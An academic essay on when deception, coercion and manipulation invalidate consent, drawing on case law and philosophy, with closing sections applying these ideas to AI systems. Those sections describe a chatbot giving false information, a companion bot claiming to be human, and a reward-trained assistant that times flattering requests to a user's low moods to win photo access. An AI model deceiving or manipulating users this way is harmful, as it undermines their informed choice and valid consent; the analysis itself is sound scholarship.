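A contract obtained by a lie is usually "voidable", meaning that it stands until the deceived party cancels it. In *Lewis v Averay* (1972), a swindler bought a car with a worthless cheque by pretending to be a well-known actor. The seller could have cancelled the sale, but by the time he discovered the fraud, the swindler had resold the car to an innocent student, who was allowed to keep it. More rarely, deception makes a contract "void", meaning that it never had any effect, as when someone is tricked into signing a completely different kind of document.

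This arrangement lets deceived people keep bargains they still want, and it protects third parties. It would work badly for sex or surgery, because a court can order someone to return a car but can't undo an operation, and nobody can withdraw consent retroactively.

In medical law, an English judge held in *Chatterton v Gerson* (1981) that a patient who understands in broad terms what a procedure involves has really consented to it. A doctor who fails to mention a risk may be negligent, but has not committed battery. This matters because a patient can sue for battery without being injured, but to win in negligence she usually has to show that the doctor's silence led to an injury she would otherwise have avoided.

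Deception about qualifications has produced conflicting results. In *R v Richardson* (1999), the Court of Appeal quashed the assault convictions of a dentist who had treated patients without telling them she was suspended. In *R v Tabassum* (2000), it upheld the convictions of a man who examined women's breasts after leading them to think he was medically qualified. The judges thought the women had consented only to a medical examination, though Richardson's patients had presumably consented only to treatment by someone allowed to practise.

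### Rubenfeld's challenge

Jed Rubenfeld argues in *The Riddle of Rape-by-Deception and the Myth of Sexual Autonomy* (2013) that rape law can't consistently rest on sexual autonomy, the right to decide for oneself whether and with whom to have sex. A lie can violate that right as surely as a threat can. If violating it is rape, people who lie about their age, job, marriage or feelings to get sex are rapists. Almost nobody accepts this, so Rubenfeld concludes that rape law must protect something else. He proposes a right of self-possession, which rape violates by taking over a person's body, as slavery and torture do, but which most lies don't violate.

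However, self-possession does not seem able to replace consent. A surgeon takes over a patient's body far more completely than most lovers do, and the patient's consent distinguishes surgery from torture. Rubenfeld's proposal also makes *Williams* hard to explain, since the choirmaster relied on a lie about what he was doing.

Another reply is that other areas of law don't treat all deception alike either. Property exchanges induced by fraud are usually only voidable, and doctors who leave out risks are usually only negligent. This answers an objection Dougherty reports, that fraud typically makes property exchanges void and sexual consent shouldn't be an exception. Rubenfeld could respond that a swindler still goes to prison, but he goes there for fraud, not robbery. This suggests that a legislature could punish some sexual deception without calling it rape.

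Until 2004, England had a separate offence of procuring a woman for sex by false pretences, and prosecutors used it for some of Jheeta's conduct. Bangladesh has a similar offence, with a maximum sentence of seven years. Its High Court has dismissed a challenge to a 2025 ordinance on the subject, according to Ajker Patrika's *High Court upholds Law on Sex obtained through false Promise of Marriage*. Prosecutors must prove that the man used a false promise of marriage and that there was a relationship of trust. Merely failing to marry someone is not a crime. A separate offence still requires lawmakers to choose which lies to punish, but it removes the pressure to treat every serious lie as rape.

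Dougherty discusses two ways of making that choice. One is to ask which lies people expect. Lies about income are common, while few people suspect that a lover is a police spy, so this approach would help Monica. But people would lose protection against a lie as it became more common. The other is to ask what partners have a duty to disclose. They might have to reveal an infection, for example, but not that they were once the victim of a sex crime. This second approach seems more promising because it accounts for the deceiver's privacy as well as the other person's choice.

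### What ordinary people count as consent

Roseanna Sommers offers a different explanation of Rubenfeld's riddle in *Commonsense Consent* (2020). She gave people more than two dozen scenarios in which someone agreed to sex, surgery, medical research, a police search or a contract because of a lie. Most participants thought the deceived person had consented, even though the lie had affected a decision that mattered to that person. The law's tolerance of sexual deception may therefore reflect how people think about consent in general rather than a special attitude to sex.

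These results don't show that participants thought the lies were harmless or the permission was valid. Someone can say that a deceived patient "consented" and mean only that she said yes. Joanna Demaree-Cotton and Sommers studied validity more directly in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (2022), using scenarios about sex, medicine and police entry. Participants were less likely to consider consent valid if the person lacked the capacity to make an autonomous decision. They did not consider it less valid if she had that capacity but didn't use it, and decided irrationally or against her own values.

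That could explain Sommers's earlier findings, since a lie leaves a person's capacity to decide intact. But the later experiments varied how people decided, not whether someone had deceived them, so this is a conjecture. Even a firm result would show only what people believe about consent, and those beliefs could be wrong.

### When an AI system tells the lie

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a man that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A court would probably also let a customer cancel a contract they made because a company's chatbot told them something false. Data-protection and consumer law add separate rules.

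The criminal law is less settled, and what follows is inference from cases about human deceivers. Courts can't convict an AI system, so they would need to find a person who used it. If a man cloned the voice of a woman's partner to get her to perform sexual acts during a call, section 76 would probably apply, as it would if he had imitated the voice himself. It would not apply if he cloned a film star's voice, because the woman would not know the star personally. An invented persona would resemble the Court of Appeal case *R v Darrell George Bingham* (2013), in which a man used two false identities to cause his girlfriend to perform sexual acts online. Courts have since cited that case for reading section 76 narrowly, so prosecutors would probably rely on section 74.

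Suppose instead that a companion chatbot claims to be human and draws a user into sexual activity on camera. Whether a partner is human seems at least as fundamental as the partner's gender, so *McNally* suggests that the lie could cancel consent. But a prosecutor would need a human defendant who intentionally caused the activity and did not reasonably believe that the user consented. A developer who had tried to prevent such lies would probably not fit that description.

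A hospital whose AI system understated a risk would probably face a negligence claim. It might face a battery claim if the system told a patient that a human surgeon would control a surgical robot and it then operated alone. A court could find that the patient had agreed to a different procedure, or, following *Richardson*, that she had agreed to this one and was mistaken only about the operator's credentials. Her case would be stronger if she had said beforehand that she would accept the operation only with a human in control.

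## Threats, pressure and offers

Jheeta's lies counted against him because they put his girlfriend under pressure, but pressure can invalidate consent even when nobody lies. A patient may fully understand an operation and agree to it only because someone will hurt her if she refuses. This is coercion, which means getting someone to agree by attaching an illegitimate penalty to refusal.

Consent given to avoid a penalty can be valid if the penalty is legitimate. *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future* (Dougherty, 2020) describes a coach who will drop a player from the team unless the player takes a steroid test. The player may agree only to keep his place, but his consent is valid because the coach is entitled to drop him. A theory of coercion has to explain how this penalty differs from those that invalidate consent.

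### Telling threats from offers

Modern discussion of coercion starts with a 1969 article by Robert Nozick. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his account, one person coerces another by credibly announcing that he will make some option worse for her, so that she avoids it partly for that reason. But a robber who says "your money or your life" and a salesman who says "no payment, no holiday" both announce what will happen if the other person refuses. To tell them apart, we need a baseline to compare refusal with. A threat makes refusal worse than the baseline, and an offer does not. The robber is making a threat because people who keep their money normally stay alive, while the salesman is making an offer because people who don't pay normally get no holiday.

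"Normally" can refer to what usually happens or to what morally ought to happen. In one of Nozick's examples, an owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave does some task. Refusing would leave the slave no worse off than usual, so the proposal is an offer in the first sense. It is a threat in the second sense, because the owner ought not to beat him at all, and refusing would leave him worse off than he ought to be.

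Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, so the owner is threatening him. This is the right answer, but the slave's preference doesn't seem to be the reason. Michael Gorr asks why preferences should matter only when the two baselines disagree. If they always mattered, an electricity company that cut off customers for not paying would be coercing them, since they would prefer free electricity.

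On Alan Wertheimer's account, a proposal coerces someone if she has no reasonable choice but to give in and if refusing would leave her worse off than she ought to be, usually because her rights would be violated. *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (Garnett 2018) illustrates the importance of rights with two pharmacists who each refuse to hand over urgently needed medicine until the customer pays $50. One runs a private business and charges a fair price. The other works for a public service that must supply the medicine free, and pockets the money. Both customers face the same choice, but only the second is coerced, because she has a right to the medicine without paying.

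On Wertheimer's approach, a police officer who legitimately says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is not coercing anyone, which sounds odd. Some philosophers therefore define coercion without moral terms. But Kiener reports in *Coercion* that these philosophers often admit they then need a further value judgement to explain when coercion invalidates consent. For questions about consent, it seems simpler to start with what people are owed.

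### Why duress undermines consent

*Why does duress undermine consent?* (Dougherty 2019) argues that whether a threat invalidates consent does not depend only on how voluntary the consent is. In its example, an unfashionable customer wants to enter the VIP area of a struggling nightclub. In one version, he threatens to take his business elsewhere. In another, he threatens to spread false rumours. Either would cost the club $1,000. The owner lets him in equally voluntarily both times, but the consent is valid only when the customer threatens to take his business elsewhere.

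Dougherty's explanation is about complaints. Suppose a bully threatens to smash a man's glasses unless the man lets himself be pinched. If the man agrees and then complains about the pinch, the bully could answer that the man consented. But the man can reply that the bully got that consent by wronging him, so his complaint still stands.

The *Complaint Principle* generalizes this reply. A person's consent is invalid, barring an exception, if:

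1. she gives it only because someone is imposing a penalty on her refusal;
2. she has a legitimate complaint against that person's making the penalty depend on her refusal; and
3. her complaint is about how the penalty changes her incentives.

The last condition excludes irrelevant complaints. If the club owner's husband threatens a boycott in a way that humiliates her, he wrongs her, but her consent to letting him in is still valid.

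The principle doesn't require the person seeking consent to intend to control anyone. A man who knows he will lose his temper if refused, and warns the other person out of kindness, still can't rely on the consent he gets. The penalty also doesn't have to violate the consent-giver's own rights. A farmer who lets a terrorist pinch him to stop a bomb from going off in a distant city has a complaint, because the terrorist has made other people's lives depend on the farmer's answer.

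Sometimes the penalty would be permissible by itself. In another of Dougherty's examples, a blackmailer has a politician's racist email and will publish it unless the politician lets him see her naked. He may publish the email, but not threaten to publish it to get her consent. Dougherty doesn't try to explain why, which leaves a gap, because applying the principle means looking for a complaint, and we need another theory to determine when there is one.

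Dougherty and Wertheimer also disagree about weak threats. Wertheimer thinks a threat invalidates consent only if the person has no reasonable choice but to give in, and Kiener suggests that a threat to break someone's windows may not be serious enough. Dougherty sets no minimum severity, as long as the threat is why the person agreed. His view is more plausible when the person making the threat is the one who wants consent. If a man gets a woman to sleep with him by threatening to break her window, he can hardly defend himself by saying that she should have let him break it.

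### A patient whose family threatens her

Threats by third parties need an exception. Suppose a bully will smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot. The bystander can't stop him, and the woman asks the bystander to smash the teapot. She consents only to avoid an illegitimate penalty, but the bystander doesn't wrong her by doing what she asks. Under Dougherty's *Authorization Principle*, consent is therefore valid if a person sincerely authorizes someone to act on her behalf in circumstances that the authorized person can't control.

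Suppose a woman's brother needs a kidney, and her parents threaten to empty her savings account unless she donates one of hers. Her surgeon knows about the threat and can't prevent it. The Complaint Principle implies that her consent is invalid unless the exception applies, which depends on exactly what her parents demand.

Suppose people threaten to take a woman's savings unless a surgeon removes one of her kidneys. She may decide that losing the kidney is the lesser evil and sincerely ask for the operation, in which case her consent is valid. But suppose they demand only that she volunteer, and will leave her savings alone even if the hospital turns her down. She might then volunteer while hoping to be rejected. Her request would be insincere, and the surgeon would wrong her by operating.

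The surgeon therefore has to ask her, in private, what will happen if he says no. If he could end the threat by telling her parents that the hospital won't accept her as a donor, the circumstances are no longer beyond his control. She would presumably want him to do that instead of operating.

Under Hyams's no-gain principle, her consent would be ineffective even when her request is sincere, because her parents get what they want by threatening to violate her rights. But if she has weighed the only options either she or the surgeon has and asked him to operate, it is hard to see how he wrongs her by doing so. Her complaint is against her parents. The surgeon may still decline, since valid consent doesn't oblige him to operate, and a hospital has good reason not to reward such threats.

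Dougherty also considers the view that the bystander lacks valid consent but acts permissibly, like a doctor who gives urgent treatment to a very drunk patient. He rejects it because most people would think that the bystander does have consent. That intuition is weaker when the case involves a kidney rather than a teapot.

### Offers that are hard to refuse

Offers can exert as much pressure as threats. In an example from Joel Feinberg, a millionaire will pay for the treatment that a poor woman's child needs to survive, but only if she sleeps with him. Feinberg considers his proposal coercive because she must either comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence. It is still an offer when compared with what would otherwise happen. It would count as a threat only if it were compared with what she is owed and the millionaire already had a duty to help.

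Pressure alone doesn't invalidate consent. Someone with a burst appendix is under enormous pressure to agree to surgery, but their consent is still valid. Dougherty's principle covers only penalties, but he suggests approaching offers similarly, by asking whether the person has a complaint against receiving the offer. The woman plausibly has one, because even if the millionaire is allowed to spend his money on something else, he isn't allowed to use her child's illness to get sex, just as the blackmailer isn't allowed to use the email.

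Whether consent is voluntary enough may also depend on why we are asking. According to *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a university lecture handout, both Feinberg and Wertheimer allow that the woman's consent could be voluntary enough to clear the millionaire of a sex crime but not to make a contract binding.

Many offers to people in need are exploitative, meaning they take unfair advantage of someone. In one of Garnett's examples, a buyer offers a person in extreme poverty $1,000 for a kidney, far below the market price, and the seller accepts because they have no other source of income. If the buyer was free to offer nothing, it is puzzling how he could wrong the seller with a deal that leaves the seller better off. The consent may be valid but the price unfair, in which case the buyer owes the seller more money. Treating the consent as invalid would take away the seller's best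 option without replacing it.

The verdict changes if the person making the offer also created the need. David Zimmerman imagines an employer who offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island, while preventing anyone there from building boats. He compares the offer with the situation the worker would be in without this interference, and concludes that the offer is coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy locates the coercion in blocking the boats rather than in offering the job.

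Joan McGregor thinks it doesn't matter how the need arose. On her account, a stronger party coerces a weaker one by taking advantage of her having nowhere else to go and of its own power to influence whether she suffers a serious evil, such as losing her health or security. Her view explains why dependence is worrying, but it would also make the private pharmacist coercive if he had the only shop in town, even if he charged a fair price.

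Garnett distinguishes coercion as a wrong, which invalidates agreements, from coercion as something bad in a person's life, namely being subject to another's will. Someone whose partner will leave unless she gives up her religious community may suffer the second kind even if the partner has every right to leave.

### When nobody knows what refusal will bring

People often agree without knowing what will happen if they don't. A threat may be a bluff, but an unloaded gun is as coercive as a loaded one if the victim can't tell the difference. A threat may also be deliberately vague so that the person making it can deny it later. Under Dougherty's *Subjective Principle*, consent is invalid if a person gives it because she thinks she will, or might, suffer a penalty for refusing, and that penalty would be illegitimate.

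Fear of what will happen after a refusal can invalidate consent even when the person who receives it has done nothing wrong. Suppose Ally emails her new roommate, Leo, to say that he can borrow her breadmaker, and explains that her last roommates bullied her when she refused a similar request. She then leaves for a retreat where he can't contact her. Dougherty thinks Leo lacks valid consent, even though he has never threatened her. If Ally had not mentioned her fear, Leo would be blameless, but her consent would still be invalid.

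Dougherty admits that the principle is hard on people like Leo, but defends it by comparing them to a guest who mistakenly takes home someone else's identical jacket. The guest isn't to blame, but the jacket still belongs to its owner. The principle needs an amendment, because as stated it would also invalidate the kidney donor's sincere request. Presumably the exception for authorization applies here too.

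### When an AI system controls a service

None of these philosophers discusses AI systems, but their accounts can be applied to two cases. In the first, a company's assistant has managed a woman's messages for years, and the company now requires permission to train its models on them. She can leave and take her files with her. In the second, a government agency uses an AI system to process a benefit people are legally owed. The system has always required them to agree to share their medical records with an insurer before it processes the benefit. The table shows what each account implies if the person agrees in order to keep the service or get the benefit.

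| What the account looks at | The company's assistant | The benefits system |
|---|---|---|
| What usually happens | Threat, since she used to have the service without this condition | Offer, since nobody gets the benefit without agreeing |
| The baseline she prefers (Nozick) | Threat | Threat |
| What she is owed (Wertheimer) | Not coercive, unless the company owes her the old terms | Coercive, if she can't reasonably do without the benefit |
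| Pressure (Feinberg) | Depends on how bad losing the service would be for her | Depends on how bad losing the benefit would be for her |
| Dependence (McGregor) | Coercive only if she has no alternative and a serious evil is at stake | Coercive if she needs the benefit to avoid a serious evil |
| Whether she has a complaint (Dougherty) | Consent valid, unless it is wrong to attach this condition | Consent invalid |

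Using what usually happens as the baseline gives the wrong answer in both cases. *Coercion* (2026), another lecture handout, reports Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices is making a poorer offer, not a threat. The company is doing much the same. The agency, like the corrupt pharmacist, is charging for something it has to provide anyway, and having always charged for it is no excuse.

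It is harder to know what a company owes people who can't practically manage without its service. If they need an AI assistant to work, bank or see a doctor, the provider plausibly owes them access on fair terms, as an electricity company does. It may still ask for whatever the service requires. An assistant can't arrange meetings without seeing a calendar, so nobody is imposing a penalty on users who lose that feature by refusing access. Requiring users to allow training on their private messages is different if the assistant works just as well without that training. Some laws limit this kind of requirement. If the company also refused to let users move their files to a competitor, it would resemble the employer who prevents people from building boats, and its condition would be coercive on Zimmerman's account.

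We can apply Dougherty's account without settling whether an AI system has intentions, because the operator imposes the condition and the system only conveys it. The operator may also be responsible for what users fear. Suppose a hospital's AI system asks a patient to share her records for research, and she agrees because she suspects that refusing would mean worse care. Under the Subjective Principle, her consent is invalid even if the hospital never considered giving her worse care. The system should therefore tell patients plainly that their care won't change if they say no.

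### When an AI system keeps asking

Suppose an assistant asks for access to a user's photographs, she refuses, and it asks again every morning until she agrees. In effect, it is proposing to stop asking if she says yes. If the baseline is what usually happens, which here is daily requests, the proposal is an offer, as the slave owner's was. But if a clear refusal entitles her to be left alone, and that is the baseline, the proposal is a threat.

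She seems entitled to that, at least until something relevant changes, such as a new feature that needs the photographs. If she agrees only to stop the requests, all three conditions of the Complaint Principle are met, and her consent is invalid. Each request is a small nuisance, but Dougherty sets no minimum. Wertheimer's account is less likely to protect her, since closing a message once a day is usually a reasonable alternative to giving in. On Feinberg's, the answer would depend on how much pressure the requests put on her.

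She might instead agree because she is worn out and no longer thinking about the question. In that case she isn't trying to avoid a penalty, and Dougherty explicitly sets aside pressure that works by draining someone's energy. But if she says yes just to make the requests stop, a consent record like the surgical robot's should still read "refused".

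## Manipulation

A user who agrees because an assistant has worn her down may believe nothing false and face no penalty for refusing. If her consent is invalid, neither deception nor coercion explains why. Philosophers usually discuss such cases as manipulation, which is influence that is neither a threat nor rational persuasion and that misuses how a person makes decisions. It is much harder to say what went wrong in these cases than after a lie or a threat, because the person may have understood the request, known that she could refuse, and agreed anyway.

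Consider three ways of getting a yes:

- *A guilt trip.* Dan wants to borrow his sister Clara's car. He tells her several times, in a wounded voice, that their mother will cry if he misses her birthday. This is true, and Clara says yes.
- *A default setting.* A hospital's website asks patients whether researchers may use their records. The hospital has ticked "yes" in advance because more patients then agree. Farah leaves the tick where it is.
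- *Flattery timed to a low mood.* A photographer wants to use his friend Greta's portrait in an advertisement. He waits until an employer has turned her down, then tells her, sincerely, how striking she looks in it. She says yes.

### Four definitions

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum think manipulation is hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they define the online kind as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. On this definition, Greta's friend has manipulated her, because she knows that he is praising the picture but not that he waited for a bad day. The hospital has manipulated Farah if she could not easily have realised how the tick would affect her. But Dan has not manipulated Clara, who can see exactly what he is doing. Susser and his co-authors accept such verdicts,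 and think that someone who gives in to an open guilt trip either could not resist, which makes it coercion, or acted on bad reasons.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, disagrees that manipulation has to stay hidden. He imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing who has never planned to have children. As she approaches 30, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them, but they still make her doubt her plans. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to stay hidden, whether a salesman's trick counted as manipulation would depend on whether the customer noticed it. This is a good objection if we are judging the salesman, but it matters less for consent, which depends on what happened to the person giving it. If Greta sees through the flattery and agrees because she wants the fee, her consent is valid.

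Robert Noggle defines manipulation by the faulty mental states it aims to produce. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters for the choice. Dan manipulates Clara if he is trying to make her feel guiltier than she should. If he sincerely thinks she ought to feel terrible, we could judge him by his own standard or an objective one, and philosophers who take this approach disagree about which to use. Greta's pleasure suits a true compliment, but the photographer wants it to distract her from whether she would like her face on the side of a bus. The account fits Farah's case badly, since she may have no faulty belief or emotion and has at most paid too little attention. Noggle has since widened his account to cover any influence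 that works by inducing a mistake, including giving in against one's own better judgement. That would cover Clara if she thinks she shouldn't lend the car and lends it anyway.

Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses reasoning. Read strictly, this describes hypnosis or subliminal messages, if they work, and perhaps the default, but not the guilt trip or the flattery. If any non-rational influence counts as bypassing reasoning, the idea covers all three, but it also covers frightening pictures about smoking and dressing well for a date. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) proposes an intermediate definition, influence that doesn't respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice, but we would still need to know what respecting that capacity requires.

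On Klenk's own definition, someone manipulates a person if he

1. aims to get her to do, think or feel something by some method, and
2. disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk first called this carelessness. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he dropped the word in favor of "indifference" because it suggested laziness, and manipulators are often meticulous. The hospital meets the definition even if sharing records is a good idea, because it chose the tick for its effect on the numbers. Dan meets it if he would have said anything that worked, but not if he was trying to get Clara to consider their mother's feelings.

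| Definition | Guilt trip | Default setting | Timed flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if Farah can't easily see how it works | Yes |
| Faulty mental states | Yes, if the guilt is excessive or Clara acts against her judgement | Doubtful | Yes, if it distorts Greta's attention |
| Bypassed reasoning (strict) | No | Perhaps | No |
| Bypassed reasoning (loose) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
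| Indifference | Yes, if Dan would have said anything that worked | Yes | Yes |

Defining manipulation by indifference gives the most natural verdicts, but it also counts much harmless behaviour as manipulation. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate small children in this sense, and suspects that manipulation is often permissible. So even if the photographer manipulated Greta by Klenk's definition, we would still have to decide whether he may use her picture.

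### Whether manipulation invalidates consent

Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, and many list its absence among the conditions of informed consent. Renzo's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helps explain why. He thinks a manipulator exploits a person's ability to act for reasons to make her respond badly to the reasons she has. Her agency then serves the manipulator's ends. If the power to consent exists to give people control over their lives, it would be strange to let a manipulator control how they use it.

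Manipulation may not always invalidate consent. The encyclopedia describes Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving, who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Suppose he plays on her fears to get her permission to block the partner's number on her phone. He should probably have found a better way, but it is hard to believe that he tampered with her phone without her consent.

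Sarah Buss's work supports the opposite view, that manipulation never invalidates consent. She argues that a manipulator leaves his target's autonomy intact because he doesn't take away her choice and even relies on her making one. She adds that an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, since falling in love often involves a good deal of it. But if we apply her point about choice to consent, it implies that consent obtained through lies is valid too. When Owen told Riya he was single, he also left the choice to her, and his lie still plausibly invalidated her consent.

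Sophie Gibert argues, more promisingly, that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, such as a right against deception. If she is correct, manipulation as such never invalidates consent, and we should identify the infringed right in each case. Greta's consent would be valid unless she has a right that her friends not take advantage of her bad days. She may have one, but the strength of Gibert's view depends on our independent grounds for believing in such rights.

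*Consent's Been Framed* (2016) argues that framing effects, in which the wording of a choice changes what people choose, sometimes threaten the validity of consent, as ignorance does. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to accept an operation when told it has a 90 percent survival rate than when told it has a 10 percent fatality rate. The article's remedy is to remove the effect, which a surgeon could try to do by giving both figures. If the patient would have agreed under either description, the framing made no difference and needs no correction.

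This seems right for manipulation generally. What remains is to say when it matters.

### Advertising, courtship and nudges

We can test for manipulation by imagining that the consent-seeker had told the other person what he was doing and why. If Greta's friend had said, "I waited until you felt bad about yourself," she might well have refused. He knew this, had reason to think it relevant, and could see that she would expect a friend to mention it. Those are Millum and Bromwich's conditions for a duty to disclose, so we can treat much hidden manipulation as a failure of disclosure.

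Most advertising passes the test, because everyone knows that an advertisement is trying to sell something. *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2023) contrasts graphic warnings on cigarette packets with a tobacco company that gets social media influencers to include its products in their posts. The warnings are emotional, but their purpose is obvious, while the company's purpose is not, and a teenager who knew of it might have reacted differently to the posts. Most courtship passes too, since a man could admit that he chose a restaurant for its candlelight and his date would probably not mind.

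A nudge is a deliberate, subtle influence meant to help people choose better without forcing them. Defenders of nudges often say that some influence is unavoidable, since a surgeon has to mention one figure first and a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a man on a crowded train will inevitably bump into people, but he may not use this as an excuse to bump a rival for a job out of the door. Nudges therefore need the same test as other influence. A cafeteria could put up a sign explaining why the fruit is at eye level, and few customers would object to having bought an apple.

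Defaults raise a different problem. If Farah never noticed that the box was already ticked, she decided nothing, and the hospital does not have her consent. If she saw the tick, understood it and left it there, telling her why the hospital had ticked the box would probably change little.

Open manipulation is a harder case. If Clara lends the car because she cares whether her mother cries, her consent is valid. If she lends it only to stop Dan's reproaches, he has attached a penalty to refusing, and Dougherty's Complaint Principle may apply. But some open manipulation involves no penalty. In an example of Moti Gorin's that Klenk discusses, a worker drinks in front of a colleague who is recovering from alcoholism, and offers her drinks, so that she will relapse and lose a promotion. Suppose a casino host openly tempts a recovering gambler to authorise a payment from her savings. People who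 give in to temptation normally still make their own choices, as Healey says of someone who has another beer. But the host has deliberately used a weakness that he knows stops her from acting on her own judgement, so he can hardly answer her complaint by saying that she consented.

No single threshold covers all these cases. Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship. This explains some of the variation, since Greta may expect more of a friend than of a billboard.

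### Undue influence

English judges developed the doctrine of undue influence, which focuses on the relationship between the parties. It allows a person to cancel a gift or contract that someone obtained by improperly using his influence over her. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), the House of Lords explained when a court may infer this without direct proof. The person must have placed trust and confidence in the other party, and the transaction must call for an explanation. The other party must then show that she acted freely, often by showing that she had independent advice. In some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the law takes the trust and influence for granted.

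In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman joined a religious sisterhood whose rules required poverty and obedience and forbade members to seek outside advice without permission. She gave the head of the sisterhood almost everything she owned. The Court of Appeal found that she would have been entitled to recover what remained of her gifts when she left, because of undue influence, although nobody had lied to or threatened her. She lost because she waited about six years after leaving to sue.

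The doctrine doesn't affect ordinary dealings. A shopper doesn't normally trust a shop to manage her affairs, and a modest birthday present to a doctor needs no explanation. The doctrine can also protect someone from a person who isn't a party to the deal. Many of the wives in *Etridge* had put up their homes as security for their husbands' debts, and the judges required banks to take steps to ensure that such wives understood what they were signing.

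A court may sometimes cancel a gift that the giver truly wanted to make, because the recipient can't prove that she wanted to. That risk is reasonable when the recipient controlled the conditions under which the giver decided and nobody else saw what happened. But the doctrine concerns gifts and contracts, and does not settle whether consent to sex or surgery is valid.

### Motives and preferences

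The doctrine of undue influence is of little help when a stranger who knows a lot about someone seeks their consent. Suppose a system infers from a man's late-night messages that he is afraid of being a bad father. Late at night, it shows him an accurate advertisement for a year of expensive tutoring. He signs, knowing what he is buying and what it costs.

Faraoni (2024), in *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology*, argues that the English and Italian contract law doctrines he examines don't deal with manipulation that affects a decision without deception. Contract law treats a person's motive for making a contract as irrelevant, but AI systems can identify that motive and target it with "hypernudges", nudges based on personal data. He proposes that consent should include the motive when an AI system has manipulated someone, and that the resulting contract should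 be "para-void", a new category between void and voidable.

Faraoni identifies a real gap, but making motives relevant is not enough to fill it. A good salesman also finds out what a customer wants and appeals to it. If the tutoring company had advertised at the school gates, it might have caused the same fear in the same father. A court would still need something like the disclosure test to explain why the late-night advertisement is worse.

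Influence can also begin long before anyone asks for consent. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Richard Pettigrew imagines someone who offers a guest an ornament because she always wants others to have what they want. She endorses this preference on reflection, but she acquired it because her family punished her whenever she sought anything for herself. Pettigrew thinks it would be somewhat wrong to take the ornament, though less wrong than taking it without an offer. Since the preference is genuine and unobjectionable in itself, only its history can explain why accepting the offer would be wrong.

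Unjust pressure doesn't always have this effect. Pettigrew's character Holt never wanted children and has one only because of pressure from society and a partner. Raising the child teaches Holt to value parts of parenthood that once seemed dull, such as imaginative play. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, that consent is fully effective. Pettigrew judges such cases by how much room and how many resources the process leaves people to make up their own minds. Holt came to value parenthood by paying attention to it, whereas fear of punishment left the owner of the ornament little room to decide what to want.

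Pettigrew writes about unjust social pressure, but his distinction can apply to an AI companion. If the companion introduces a user to opera and she grows to love it, she can validly agree to buy a ticket. If it spends a year showing her only evidence that people who keep secrets are bad friends and she then lets it read her diary, her permission is suspect, even if she now sincerely believes in total openness. A consent record that began with the request to read the diary would leave out that year of selective evidence.

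### Definitions for AI systems

Micah Carroll and colleagues (2023) characterise manipulation by AI systems using four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) define the first three in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward during training. It has intent if we can understand its behaviour as the result of reasoning or planning about some objective, whatever is going on inside it. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of the specific ways the system is trying to change them.

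Suppose a company rewards an assistant whenever a user lets it see her photographs. The assistant learns to ask late in the evening, after she has written about a bad day, and to open with a compliment. The reward gives it an incentive. Franklin and colleagues cite a four-part test for intent: the system could have acted otherwise, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will bring the outcome about, and benefits from it. This assistant meets the third condition if it asks when it predicts she will say yes, whereas one that asked at random times would not. Its influence is also covert, because she doesn't know why it asks when it does.

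Franklin and colleagues warn that covertness is only a rough guide to manipulation, since guilt trips can be obvious. Harm is a poor guide to consent because an assistant can lack permission even when everything turns out well. The user may be delighted to have her photographs backed up, just as the homeowner never suffers from the stranger's nap. A regulator may still want to concentrate on harmful systems.

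*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines manipulative outputs as those that are likely to change a user's behaviour, beliefs or preferences, and that exploit cognitive biases or misrepresent information in ways likely to damage her decision-making. The definition does not mention intent. The paper distinguishes harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome, and notes that existing safeguards focus on outcomes. For consent, the process matters more, because it is part of the history that determines whether a yes is valid.

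El-Sayed and colleagues therefore look for the psychological mechanisms through which a system persuades and the model features that trigger them. Developers could then train classifiers to detect manipulative text or instruct a model to avoid it. This is practical, but real conversations can mix manipulation with legitimate persuasion. A fitness coach may cite sound evidence about exercise and shame a client about her body in the same session. A classifier would also miss the manipulation in the assistant's compliments if it checked them one at a time, because the manipulation lies in their timing. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long conversations allow influence in small, sometimes unnoticeable steps, so a developer would have to examine many conversations together.

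It is often unclear whether an AI system intends anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several responses. We could say that manipulation never requires intent, or that it does and machines therefore can't manipulate, or that they manipulate only in a looser sense. We could also hold a designer responsible for taking too little care to prevent manipulative behaviour. This last option helps assign blame, but a user's consent may be invalid even if the designer was careful.

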